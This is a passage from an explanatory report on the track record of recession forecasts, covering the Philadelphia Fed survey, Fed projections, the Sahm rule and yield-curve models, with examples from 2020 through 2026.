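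Fed policymakers made a smaller error in the same direction. Their median projection for year-end unemployment was 9.3 percent in June and still 7.6 percent in September. They had more data than the panel had in May, including the first signs of rehiring, so their smaller error does not show that they were better forecasters.

The panel corrected its forecasts in steps. In August it raised its growth forecast for the third quarter from 10.6 to 19.1 percent and lowered its unemployment forecasts, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020). BEA's first estimate of growth for that quarter was 33.1 percent. In May the panel expected GDP to fall 5.6 percent for the whole year. It reduced that figure to 5.2 percent in August and 3.5 percent in November. The panel also lowered its unemployment forecasts again in November, according to the Philadelphia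 Fed's *Slower Near-Term Growth but Brighter Outlook for Employment* (2020).

Forecasters underestimated unemployment in the 2007–09 recession and overestimated it in 2020. Adding a few percentage points to the 2020 forecasts to correct for the earlier error would have made them less accurate.

### Forecasts of recessions in 63 countries

The US record is not unusual. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They compared the average of private forecasts collected by Consensus Economics with forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They counted any year in which GDP fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years. A recession counts as foreseen if the forecast for that year's growth was negative.

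| When the forecast was made | Recessions foreseen by private forecasters (of 153) | Recessions foreseen by the IMF (of 153) | Average overestimate of growth by private forecasters (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 4.8 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 81 | 2.0 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 113 | 0.4 |

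Private forecasters predicted 3 percent of recessions in April of the year before and 77 percent by October of the recession year, but still missed 35. The IMF's results were almost the same, much as the Fed's errors resemble those of US private forecasters. False alarms were much rarer than misses. In their April forecasts for the following year, private forecasters predicted only 13 recessions, eight of which did not happen.

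In one example, the private consensus in January 2008 was that the US economy would grow by about 3 percent in 2009. Forecasters lowered that figure over the next two years until it reached the actual outcome, about −3 percent. An and colleagues found this gradual adjustment in most recessions. Forecasters usually noticed in the year before a recession that growth would be weaker than normal, but cut their forecasts far too little.

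An and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, so these sudden crises do not account for most of the misses. Because forecasters also underestimated strong booms, reluctance to publish bad news is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The test is strict in that it counts only point forecasts. A group that sees a 45 percent chance of recession and expects growth of 0.5 percent has missed the recession by this standard, although it has given a useful warning. The test also leaves out shorter or milder recessions because it uses calendar years. The US recession of 2001 would not qualify, because average GDP was higher in 2001 than in 2000. The 153 cases are also not independent, since many countries entered recession together in 2009.

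Earlier work by Loungani and other colleagues suggests that the annual definition does not explain the result. A column on VoxEU reports that forecasters did no better when the researchers dated recessions from quarterly data or looked at earlier periods. It also reports that in September 2009 forecasters predicted that eight countries would be in recession in 2010, and they were right about three.

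### When each source signalled a recession

The table below shows a signal where a source's main forecast had GDP falling. Figures in brackets show what the source forecast instead, or the risk it estimated. In 1990 and 2001 the Fed's policymakers published projections only for full years, so a decline lasting two or three quarters might not have appeared in them.

| Recession and source | About a year before the peak | In the last months before the peak, or at the peak | First forecast of falling GDP |
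|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91, survey and other private forecasters | No (28% risk for 1990:Q2) | No (20% risk for 1990:Q3, in December 1989) | November 1990, 4 months after the peak |
| 1990–91, Fed policymakers | No | No (growth of 1½–2%) | None for a full year |
| 2001, survey | No | Raised risk only (32% for 2001:Q2) | November 2001, 8 months after |
| 2001, Fed policymakers | No | No (growth of 2–2½%) | None for a full year |
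| 2007–09, survey | No (growth of 3.0% in 2008) | No (growth of 2.2% in 2008:Q1) | November 2008, 11 months after; 47% risk in February 2008 |
| 2007–09, Fed policymakers | No (growth of 2.9% in 2008) | No (growth of 1.8–2.5% in 2008) | October 2008, 10 months after |
| 2007–09, Fed staff | No | No (growth of 1.6–1.7% in 2008) | March 2008, 3 months after |
| 2020, survey | No (growth of 2.0% in 2020) | No (14.9% risk for 2020:Q2) | May 2020, 3 months after |
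| 2020, Fed policymakers | No | No (growth of 2.0% in 2020) | June 2020, 4 months after |

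## Why did forecasters warn of recessions in 2022–23 and 2025 that did not come?

Forecasters feared a recession in 2022 and 2023 because the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to bring down inflation, and in the spring of 2025 because the United States was raising tariffs. GDP instead grew by a little over 3 percent during 2023 and about 2 percent during 2025, and the NBER has dated no recession in either period. One outcome cannot prove a probability wrong, but forecasters' predictions of GDP growth for 2023 were much too low.

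### The warnings of late 2022

In October 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* asked 66 economists how likely a recession was within 12 months. The average answer was 63 percent, up from 49 percent in July, according to Kanebridge News' *Economists Now Expect a Recession, Job Losses by Next Year*. The economists expected GDP to fall slightly in each of the first two quarters of 2023 and employers to cut more than 30,000 jobs a month in the second and third quarters. About 59 percent thought the Fed would raise rates too far.

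The Philadelphia Fed surveyed its own panel a month later. The table combines results from its *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) and *First Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023).

| Quarter | Median growth forecast, November 2022 (annual rate, percent) | Median growth forecast, February 2023 (percent) | Risk of a negative quarter, November 2022 (percent) | Risk of a negative quarter, February 2023 (percent) |
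|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023:Q1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 40.4 |
| 2023:Q2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| 2023:Q3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 46.1 | 44.9 |
| 2023:Q4 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 43.5 | 40.6 |

According to the newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes, the anxious index of 47.2 percent was the highest since the second quarter of 2009, and the 43.5 percent risk four quarters ahead was the highest any panel had given up to then. The newsletter described the 43.5 percent as the chance of a recession over the next four quarters, but it is only the chance that GDP would fall in the fourth quarter of 2023. Yardeni QuickTakes expected a slowdown instead of a recession, partly because so many people were already predicting a recession.

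The panel's median forecasts never showed GDP shrinking for two quarters in a row. The 16 participants in a smaller Philadelphia Fed survey, the *Livingston Survey* (2022), were more pessimistic and expected GDP to shrink at an annual rate of 1.0 percent in the second half of 2023.

Fed policymakers projected growth without a recession, but their unemployment forecasts were hard to reconcile with that. In December 2022 the median projection for 2023 was growth of 0.5 percent, with unemployment rising from 3.7 to 4.6 percent. *Don't Call it a Pivot*, from the newsletter Apricitas, pointed out that an increase of nearly one percentage point had never occurred outside a recession in modern US history. At least 16 of the 19 participants projected unemployment of 4.4 percent or higher, since the central tendency published by the Federal Reserve began at that rate.

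A reporter asked the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, why a projection of 0.5 percent growth and a large rise in unemployment was not a recession forecast. Powell replied, "I don't think it would qualify as a recession, though," because growth was positive (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Powell’s Press Conference*, 2022). His answer relied on GDP alone, but by the NBER's criteria a year with those figures could well contain a recession.

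The Fed's staff were more explicit. *Fed staff drop US recession forecast, Powell says* reports that in November 2022 they thought a recession "almost as likely" as their main forecast of slow growth. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, they made a mild recession starting later that year their main forecast, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*. According to the May minutes, which the blog Calculated Risk excerpted in *FOMC Minutes* (2023), they expected GDP to fall modestly in the fourth quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. In July the staff dropped the recession from their forecast.

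### How 2023 turned out

GDP grew in every quarter of 2023. The table compares the forecasts with what happened. The panel's growth figure combines its four quarterly medians.

| Forecast for 2023 | Growth over the year (percent) | Unemployment at the end of the year (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fed median, September 2022 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| *Wall Street Journal* average, October 2022 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| Philadelphia Fed panel, November 2022 | about 0.9 | 4.4 |
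| Fed median, December 2022 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Outcome | a little over 3 | about 3.8 |

Both outcomes were outside the full range of the Fed's December projections. The highest projection for growth was 1.0 percent, and the lowest for unemployment was 4.0 percent.

Forecasters raised their growth forecasts only as new data came in. Federal Reserve figures show that the Fed's median projection for 2023 growth rose from 1.0 percent in June 2023 to 2.6 percent in December, and even the December median was too low. The Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023) shows that its panel's forecast for annual-average growth in 2023 rose from 0.7 percent in November 2022 to 2.4 percent a year later.

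In November 2023 the panel still put the risk of a fall in GDP that quarter at 31.8 percent, and it raised its estimates for the following three quarters, the Philadelphia Fed reported. Business economists had become less worried by early 2024, when only a quarter of those in a NABE survey expected a recession that year. They thought an outside shock, such as a conflict involving China, was a more likely cause than high interest rates, according to Fortune (2024).

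### Why higher interest rates did not cause a recession

The economy was stronger than forecasters expected even though interest rates also rose further than they had assumed. The *Wall Street Journal*'s economists expected the federal funds rate to peak at about 4.6 percent, and the Fed's December median projection for the end of 2023 was 5.1 percent. The Fed raised the rate to between 5.25 and 5.5 percent in July and kept it there for the rest of the year.

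Powell had offered one explanation in advance, that employers could respond to weaker demand by withdrawing vacancies, so unemployment might rise less than in the past. In December 2022 employers had far more vacancies than there were available workers, and many were reluctant to lay people off because hiring had been so hard. Powell also acknowledged that, judging by history, unemployment would rise more than policymakers had projected. Vacancies fell from about 12 million in early 2022 to about 9 million at the end of 2023, while unemployment barely changed.

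Powell made this argument before the outcome was known, which makes it good evidence. But it explains only why the labour market could cool without mass layoffs, not why GDP grew by 3 percent.

A larger supply of workers helps to explain that. By early 2023 the share of people aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work had returned to its pre-pandemic level, as Fed policymakers noted in March. Immigration also rose sharply. With more workers available, companies could produce more without raising wages as much. Repaired supply chains similarly eased pressure on goods prices, and Powell said in December that goods inflation had started to fall.

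In 2023, the economy grew much faster than forecast, while PCE inflation was a little below 3 percent, compared with the Fed's December 2022 median projection of 3.1 percent. This combination suggests that supply improved more than forecasters expected. If strong demand alone had kept the economy growing, inflation should have stayed higher than expected.

Households could buy the extra output partly because they had saved unusually large amounts during the pandemic. In March 2023 Fed policymakers attributed a pickup in consumer spending to these savings, strong job gains and rising real incomes. They also thought unusually warm weather and problems with seasonal adjustment had probably exaggerated the pickup. The contribution of the savings is uncertain because any estimate depends on how much households would have saved without the pandemic, and because rising employment and incomes would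 have supported spending anyway.

Government borrowing probably helped too. The federal deficit roughly doubled, from about $1 trillion in the 2022 fiscal year to about $2 trillion in 2023, excluding the accounting effects of a student-loan cancellation plan that the Supreme Court struck down. Such a large increase is unusual when unemployment is low. But it overstates the boost to demand, because much of it came from higher interest payments and lower tax revenue from investment gains, which affect spending less than direct government purchases do.

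Many borrowers also felt little effect from higher rates. Most American homeowners have fixed-rate mortgages, so their payments stayed the same when the rate on new 30-year loans rose from about 3 percent in 2021 to almost 8 percent in October 2023. Many large companies had borrowed at low fixed rates too. Sales of existing homes, which usually require a new mortgage, fell in 2023 to their lowest level in almost 30 years while consumer spending kept growing, which supports this explanation. One economist in the *Wall Street Journal* survey, Aneta Markowska of the investment bank Jefferies, had expected higher rates and a stronger dollar to take about 2.5 percentage points off growth in 2023.

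The Fed staff forecast a recession because they assumed banks would cut lending after the failures of March 2023. They noted at the time that growth would probably be stronger than forecast if the effects of the failures faded quickly. The Fed and other agencies intervened to calm the banking system. By July, spending and activity had been stronger than the staff expected since the banking trouble began, according to the minutes quoted by Calculated Risk.

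Early data also made the economy look slightly weaker than it was. In December 2022 Powell said GDP was roughly unchanged over the first three quarters of the year. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve listed growth over 2022 as 0.9 percent, and BEA has since raised its estimate to 1.3 percent. That revision, of less than half a point, can explain only a small part of a forecast error of more than 2.5 points.

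One episode is not enough to measure how much each cause contributed. Labour supply has the strongest support because it can explain both the high growth and the fall in inflation. Savings, deficits and fixed-rate debt are plausible reasons for strong demand, but their effects overlapped in time, and economists mostly estimated them afterwards.

### The Sahm rule's signal in 2024

The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in May 2024, 4.1 percent in June and 4.3 percent in July. The three-month average was 4.13 percent, 0.53 percentage points above its low of 3.60 percent over the previous year. That gap exceeded the Sahm rule's threshold of 0.50 points. In past decades, crossing the threshold had almost always meant that a recession had begun.

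Unemployment can rise because people lose jobs or because more people start looking for them. Suppose 160 million people are in the labour force and 3.6 percent of them, or 5.76 million, are unemployed. If another million people start looking for work and none has found a job yet, the rate rises to

(5.76 + 1) ÷ (160 + 1) ≈ 4.2 percent.

The 0.6-point rise would trigger the rule even though nobody has lost a job. In a typical recession, by contrast, layoffs raise unemployment, the people laid off spend less, and other businesses then cut jobs too.

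The situation in 2024 was closer to the example. The labour force was growing, partly because of immigration, and companies were hiring more slowly but laying off few people. Workers on temporary layoff, who expect to be recalled, accounted for about 250,000 of the roughly 350,000 increase in the number of unemployed in July. In August, Claudia Sahm said that she did not think the economy was in recession and that the growing labour force was probably exaggerating her rule's signal. The unemployment rate was back at 4.1 percent by September, and GDP grew at an annual rate of about 3 percent in the third quarter.

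The Fed cut its interest rate by half a percentage point in September 2024. The cut may have reduced the risk of a later downturn, but it came too late to explain why no recession had begun by July of that year.

The unemployment rate eventually rose by a full point without a recession, from 3.4 percent in April 2023 to 4.4 percent in September 2025. Apricitas had described such an increase as unprecedented outside a recession, but it took almost two and a half years instead of one.

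### The tariff scare of 2025

Forecasters were already raising their estimates of recession risk because they feared tariffs before President Trump announced tariffs on most imports on April 2, 2025. Fund managers, strategists and analysts surveyed by CNBC in March put the probability of a recession at 36 percent on average, up from 23 percent in January, according to NBC New York (2025). They also cut their growth forecast for the year from 2.4 to 1.7 percent and named tariffs as the main threat to the economy. The bond investor Jeffrey Gundlach put the chance of a recession at 50 to 60 percent, NBC Philadelphia reported.

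The Philadelphia Fed's panel answered the survey in the first half of May. Trump had paused many of the tariffs by then, but those on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent, and BEA had just reported a fall in first-quarter GDP. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters See Higher Growth in 2025* (2025) and *Forecasters Predict Slightly Higher Growth in 2025 and 2026* (2025) report the panel's risk estimates over the rest of the year.

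| Quarter | Risk of a negative quarter, May 2025 (percent) | August 2025 (percent) | November 2025 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025:Q3 | 36.1 | 22.8 | – |
| 2025:Q4 | 33.9 | 29.6 | 22.9 |
| 2026:Q1 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 24.0 |
| 2026:Q2 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.3 |

In May the panel put the risk highest for the nearest quarter in the table and steadily lower for later quarters. In quieter times the estimated risk usually rises with the horizon, as it did in February 2020. The panel was therefore worried about a particular danger in the second half of 2025. Its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 hardly changed all year.

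The risk of recession fell because tariff policy changed. In mid-May the United States and China agreed to cut their tariffs on each other for 90 days, and the US rate on most Chinese goods fell by 115 percentage points. By August the panel had raised its forecast for third-quarter growth from 0.9 to 1.3 percent, still far below BEA's first estimate of 4.3 percent.

The Fed's medians for 2025 moved much less than the panel's probabilities:

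| Meeting | Median growth over 2025 (percent) | Median unemployment, end of 2025 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| March 2025 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| June 2025 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| September 2025 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| December 2025 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Outcome | about 2 | about 4.5 |

These forecasts were fairly accurate. The median unemployment forecast was right from June onward, and the median growth forecast was off by at most about 0.6 percentage point. Policymakers expressed concern about a worse outcome in their answers about risk, which leaned further toward weak growth in March 2025 than at any other meeting through that June.

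Missing data made the economy harder to judge at the end of 2025. A government shutdown delayed BEA's estimate of third-quarter GDP, so in November the panel had to forecast a quarter that was over. The Bureau of Labor Statistics never produced an unemployment rate for October. In *FOMC Projections*, the blog Calculated Risk (2025) described the Fed as "flying blind" on unemployment at its December meeting. It also warned that a rate of 4.6 percent over the next few months might be a sign of recession, but unemployment fell in 2026.

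### Is a 40 percent risk that does not happen an error?

A forecaster who gives a 40 percent chance of a recession thinks it more likely that there will be none, so a year without a recession does not show that the forecast was wrong. Even the *Wall Street Journal*'s 63 percent left a 37 percent chance of no recession.

A single outcome still provides a little evidence. Suppose a reader in November 2022 thinks it equally likely that the true risk for the next quarter is 47.2 percent, as the panel estimated, or 12.5 percent, the historical rate. Growth had a 52.8 percent chance in the first case and an 87.5 percent chance in the second. Once GDP grows, the probability that the historical rate was the right one rises from 50 percent to

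0.875 ÷ (0.875 + 0.528) ≈ 62 percent.

The reader should trust the panel's estimate somewhat less, but has little reason to reject it.

The panel gave risks for all four quarters of 2023, and GDP fell in none of them. If the quarters were independent, the panel's figures would imply only an 8 percent chance of that:

0.528 × 0.506 × 0.539 × 0.565 ≈ 0.08.

At the historical rate, the chance of a year with no negative quarter would be 59 percent. The same reader would then be 88 percent sure that the historical rate was the better guide. But forecasters who fear a single recession raise their estimates for several quarters at once. If GDP could fall in the other quarters only when it also fell in the second, the panel's figures would imply a 51 percent chance of no negative quarter, and the four quarters would provide hardly more evidence than one.

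Separate episodes are more informative. If forecasters gave a 40 percent risk in six unrelated episodes and no downturn followed any of them, there would be good reason to think the estimates too high, since the chance of such a run would be only about 5 percent (0.6⁶) if they were accurate. The two scares provide only two such cases. The anxious index was 47.2 percent in November 2022 and 36.1 percent in May 2025, so by those estimates the chance that GDP would grow in the quarter after each survey was about 34 percent.

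Policy also changed after some of the warnings. A forecaster in May 2025 might have judged the danger from 145 percent tariffs correctly, but those tariffs did not last. Policy changes do less to excuse the 2022 forecasts, because the Fed raised rates further than forecasters had assumed.

This defence of the probabilities does not cover the growth forecasts for 2023. The Fed's December 2022 projections listed a typical error of 1.6 percentage points for growth in the following year, but growth exceeded the projection by about 2.7 points. If errors follow a normal curve, growth that far above the projection has only about a 5 percent chance. The unemployment miss of 0.8 point was smaller than the typical error of 1.1 points. The forecasts of near-zero growth would look reasonable if the economy had narrowly avoided a recession, but growth of 3 percent is much stronger evidence that forecasters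 had misjudged the economy.

The false alarms also make the anxious index harder to use as a warning. It stood at 43 percent in February 2008, two months into a severe recession, but at 47 percent in November 2022, and no recession followed. Any threshold low enough to give a warning in February 2008 would also have given one in November 2022. A threshold low enough to catch the 32 percent reading before the 2001 recession would also have produced a false alarm in May 2025.

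## How reliable are the survey's probabilities, and do other signals beat them?

The Philadelphia Fed panel's probabilities have been useful for the current quarter and the next one. Three and four quarters ahead, they have been no better than repeating the historical rate. A simple model that uses only interest rates beat the panel at those longer horizons for decades, but it gave a strong false alarm for 2024.

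### Skill and calibration by horizon

In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (2006), Lahiri and Wang tested the panel's average probabilities from the end of 1968 to the second quarter of 2004. Output fell in 20 of those 143 quarters, or 14 percent. They judged each quarter by the figures BEA published the following July, and their results hardly changed when they used BEA's first estimates instead.

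They compared the panel's Brier score at each horizon with the score of someone who always answers 14 percent:

skill score = 1 − (panel's Brier score ÷ Brier score of the constant forecast).

A perfect forecaster would have a skill score of 1. A score of 0 means the panel did no better than the constant forecast, and a negative score means it did worse.

| Quarters ahead | Brier score | Skill score | Average stated risk (percent) | Share of quarters that were negative (percent) | Average risk for quarters when output fell (percent) | Average risk for other quarters (percent) |
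|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.077 | 0.36 | 19.7 | 14.0 | 55.7 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.19 | 19.7 | 14.1 | 38.8 | 16.6 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.06 | 18.7 | 14.2 | 26.2 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.00 | 17.8 | 14.3 | 19.8 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 0.127 | −0.05 | 18.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 |

On average, the panel overstated the risk of a fall in output at every horizon, by 3.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Its bigger weakness was in predicting when output would fall. Four quarters ahead, it gave the same average risk, 18.1 percent, to quarters when output fell and quarters when it did not.

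The constant forecast has an unfair advantage because nobody in 1968 could have known that output would fall in 14 percent of quarters. The panel looked considerably better when Lahiri and Wang compared it with a forecast that always repeats last quarter's outcome. But that benchmark is easier to beat, and the two averages in the last row are still identical.

Lahiri and Wang also split the Brier score into three parts:

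Brier score = variation in the outcome + miscalibration − resolution.

The variation in the outcome is the score of the constant forecast. Miscalibration is the penalty for stated probabilities that differ from the observed frequencies, and resolution is the reward for sorting quarters into groups with different risks. One quarter ahead, variation is 0.122, miscalibration is 0.011 and resolution is 0.031. Four quarters ahead, variation is still 0.122 and miscalibration is similar at 0.016, but resolution is two-thirds lower at 0.010.

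The panel's forecasts for distant quarters also stay within a narrow range. Through 2004, its average estimate of the risk reached about 80 percent for the current quarter but only about 30 percent for three or four quarters ahead. In November 2022 the panel went far above that range when it put the risk four quarters ahead at 43.5 percent, but GDP grew in the forecast quarter.

### What a given reading has meant

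Lahiri and Wang report how many quarters of falling output a reader of the survey would have caught, and how many false alarms they would have had, at different warning thresholds. Those rates can be used to estimate how often output fell after the survey gave different probabilities.

| Panel's average risk | Output fell, one quarter ahead | Output fell, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 1 of 78 (1%) | 5 of 44 (11%) |
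| 15–25% | 3 of 26 (12%) | 10 of 69 (14%) |
| 25–35% | 6 of 16 (38%) | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Over 35% | 10 of 22 (45%) | no such readings |

The one-quarter-ahead column covers the anxious index. Output rarely fell after a reading below 15 percent, and it fell about half the time after a reading above 35 percent. Later episodes fit this pattern. The index was at 47 percent in both August 2008 and November 2022, and GDP fell steeply after the first reading but grew after the second.

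The anxious index was 20.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Output fell after only 3 of the 26 readings between 15 and 25 percent, which suggests a risk closer to 12 percent, about the historical rate for a negative quarter. But with so few cases, the record is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 30 percent.

A reader who warned whenever the one-quarter-ahead risk passed 25 percent would have caught 16 of the 20 negative quarters but also raised 22 false alarms, so most of the warnings would have been wrong. The false-alarm rate, the share of other quarters with a warning, would have been only 18 percent, but there were six times as many of those quarters as negative ones.

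The survey's probabilities are much less reliable at longer horizons. Catching 90 percent of negative quarters would have meant accepting a false-alarm rate of 16 percent for the current quarter, 19 percent for the next, 64 percent two quarters ahead and 91 percent four quarters ahead, which amounts to warning almost all the time.

The 2006 draft described the forecasts as well calibrated at every horizon because standard tests did not reject that conclusion. On one of the tests, the four-quarter forecasts came closest to perfect calibration. Passing such a test is not very impressive, since a constant forecast near the historical rate would pass too. Twenty negative quarters are also too few to distinguish reliably between a true rate of 14 percent and one of 18 percent. A later version, *Evaluating Probability Forecasts for GDP Declines Using Alternative Methodologies* (Lahiri and Wang,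 2012), found significant skill up to two quarters ahead but concluded that the forecasts lacked calibration.

### How sure individual forecasters are

The panel's averages can look cautious even when its members are overconfident. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore examined 16,559 forecasts from the survey in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). According to The Irish Times (2024), forecasters were 53 percent confident on average but correct only 23 percent of the time. When they were 100 percent confident, they were wrong about a third of the time.

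These forecasts cover ranges of outcomes, such as annual GDP growth within a given band, so the result does not directly measure the accuracy of the quarterly risks. The width of the ranges on the survey form also affects how forecasters spread their probabilities.

Forecasters can be overconfident individually even when the average risk they report is too high. If four of five forecasters are certain that GDP will grow next quarter and the other is certain that it will fall, the average risk of a fall is 20 percent, even though none of them has left any room for error.

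Forecasters seem to judge their own uncertainty better at short horizons. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2024), reported that for horizons of less than a year, forecasters' stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors and tracked changes in their accuracy. Neither was true beyond a year. A single figure for all forecasts, like Campbell and Moore's 23 percent, can't show that difference.

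Combining the individual answers differently might make the survey's probabilities more accurate. Lahiri, Peng and Zhao (2013), in *Testing the Value of Probability Forecasts for Calibrated Combining*, found that the number of panel members whose forecasts had any value dropped sharply as the horizon lengthened. When they averaged only the valuable forecasts and recalibrated the result, it beat the simple average at every horizon. But anyone who wants this improved forecast has to calculate it from the individual answers, and needs a long enough record for each forecaster to judge whose answers to include.

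### The yield-curve model

The best-known alternative to the survey uses the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates on US government debt, also called the term spread. Long-term rates are usually higher. The curve inverts when they fall below short-term rates, which can happen when investors expect the Fed to cut rates, as it normally does in a weakening economy. A chart from Liberty Street Economics shows the gap between ten-year and one-year rates falling below zero before every recession since 1950.

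The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* converts the spread into a probability with what statisticians call a probit model:

probability of recession 12 months ahead = Φ(α + β × spread).

The spread is the ten-year Treasury rate minus the three-month rate, averaged over a month. Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number, so the probability is always between 0 and 1. The New York Fed estimated the constant α and the coefficient β from data for 1959 to 2009, and its published probabilities correspond to an α of about −0.533 and a β of about −0.633.

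In April 2026 the spread was 0.626 percentage point. The probability of recession in April 2027 was therefore

Φ(−0.533 − 0.633 × 0.626) = Φ(−0.929) ≈ 17.6 percent.

In May 2023, near the deepest point of the last inversion, the spread was about −1.7 points. For May 2024 that gives

Φ(−0.533 + 0.633 × 1.7) = Φ(0.543) ≈ 71 percent.

The model's recession probability is 30 percent when the spread is zero and passes 50 percent only when the spread falls below about −0.84. An inversion alone is therefore not enough to make recession more likely than not in the model.

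These figures are the chance that the economy will be in recession in a given month, while the survey's are the chance that GDP will fall in a given quarter, so the two are not directly comparable. The economy has been in recession in about 12 percent of months since late 1968, so the April 2026 figure was only moderately above normal.

In 2009 the economists Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams published a fairer comparison, in which the panel and a yield-curve model both predicted quarters of falling GDP. They re-estimated the model over time, using only data that forecasters could have had at each point. The panel was clearly better for the current quarter, for which it already had some monthly data. Its advantage faded one and two quarters ahead, and the model was more accurate three and four quarters ahead.

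That test is less demanding than it may seem, because the panel had no skill at those horizons by Lahiri and Wang's measure. But the result has held up well. In *The continuing power of the yield spread in forecasting recessions*, Croushore and Marsten reached the same conclusion after adding the 2007–09 recession and trying different starting and ending dates, different versions of GDP and a moving window of data instead of an expanding one.

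Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, extended the test to the end of 2023. The spread still did relatively well at the survey's longer horizons, as did a measure of financial conditions. But the inversion was deepest in mid-2023, so the model's highest probabilities were for 2024, just after the test ended.

### The missing recession of 2024

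The spread between ten-year and three-month rates turned negative in late 2022 and stayed negative for about two years. In late 2024 Econbrowser reported recession probabilities from a term-spread model of 58 percent for May and 40 percent for October. The NBER has not dated a recession in either month.

Bad luck is a possible explanation, but the model's parameters also depend on the years used to estimate them. In *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, Chinn (2026) estimated a version that adds the short-term interest rate to the spread, and counted a probability above 33 percent as a warning. With data from 1960 to 2018, the model caught every recession after 1960 except the pandemic one, which he set aside as atypical, but it gave a false alarm for 2024.

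When Chinn included data through August 2026, the model no longer predicted the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, and it still gave a false alarm for 2024. A long yield curve inversion without a recession weakens the estimated link between inversions and recessions, which lowers the probabilities for every other inversion. The 2022–24 inversion still has the highest probability because it was deeper than the ones before those three recessions.

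Invented coefficients show how this can happen. Suppose new data change the constant from −0.533 to −0.8 and the coefficient from −0.633 to −0.35.

| Spread (percentage points) | Probability with the New York Fed's coefficients | Probability with the invented coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 41% | 27% |
| −1.7 | 71% | 42% |

At a threshold of 33 percent, both inversions produce a warning in the first column of probabilities, but only the deeper one does in the second. The New York Fed's own coefficients still come from data that end in 2009, so its 17.6 percent recession probability for April 2027 does not reflect the failure in 2024.

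Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) summarises a paper in which Chinn and the economist Laurent Ferrara looked for the cause. They measured each model's fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than a constant probability and approaches 1 as the fit becomes perfect. The model that used only the spread had a pseudo-R² of 0.33 on data from before 2020 and 0.26 on the full data.

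One possibility was a change in the term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term debt. When the premium is unusually low, the yield curve can invert even if nobody expects rate cuts. Adding an estimate of the premium made little difference.

Chinn and Ferrara then added the expected change in unemployment to the model. Investors may expect rate cuts because they foresee rising unemployment or because inflation is falling, and only the first is a reason to expect a recession. Adding this variable brought the recession probability for 2024 below a 40 percent threshold, but the model then missed the 2007–09 recession, and its overall fit hardly improved.

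Adding the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, improved the model most, raising its pseudo-R² to 0.57. The model signalled the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09 and gave no false alarm in 2024. This fits the evidence that fixed-rate mortgages and company debt protected many borrowers from higher rates. An inverted curve may be much less dangerous when most borrowers' payments are not rising.

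There are good reasons to take this result seriously. Before they could see that 2024 had passed without a recession, Chinn and Ferrara (2024) had already found, in *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables*, that the ratio improved the fit in many countries. The model with the ratio also gets 2024 right when they estimate it using only data from before 2020. That version catches the 2001 recession but not the pandemic one. The ratio also helps explain why a deep inversion gave a misleading signal in Germany.

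But the new model's success is based on very few recessions, and a variable could separate three or four recessions from one false alarm by chance. Chinn and Ferrara also tried several variables, which makes it more likely that one would fit well. Another inversion would provide a convincing test, especially if the debt service ratio and the spread gave different forecasts.

Evidence from other countries suggests that the yield curve's failure in 2024 was not unique to the United States. Econbrowser's *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?* notes that the curve inverted in 2022 in every country in its sample except Japan, and that recessions did not consistently follow. Some recessions in the sample began without an inversion. Chinn and Ferrara found that the spread predicted recessions accurately in the United States, Canada and Germany before 2020 and less accurately afterwards.

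The yield curve did not signal a recession in late 2026. On November 23 the ten-year rate was 0.29 percentage points above the two-year rate, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals across four measures* (2026). The New York Fed uses a different spread, so this value can't go into the formula above. After 2024, the yield curve deserves less weight in either direction than its earlier record would justify.

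### Models of whether a recession has already begun

Some models estimate whether the economy is in recession now, which is useful because the NBER takes so long to announce a peak. The Sahm rule uses unemployment alone, and EconoTimes reported that its reading was zero in November 2026.

The economists Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger use four of the monthly series that the NBER's committee follows, including payrolls and industrial production. They assume the economy is always in either expansion or recession, and calculate the probability of recession from how the four series move together. James Hamilton's index applies a similar method to GDP alone. Hamilton takes a reading above 67 percent to mean that a recession has begun and a later reading below 33 percent to mean that it has ended.

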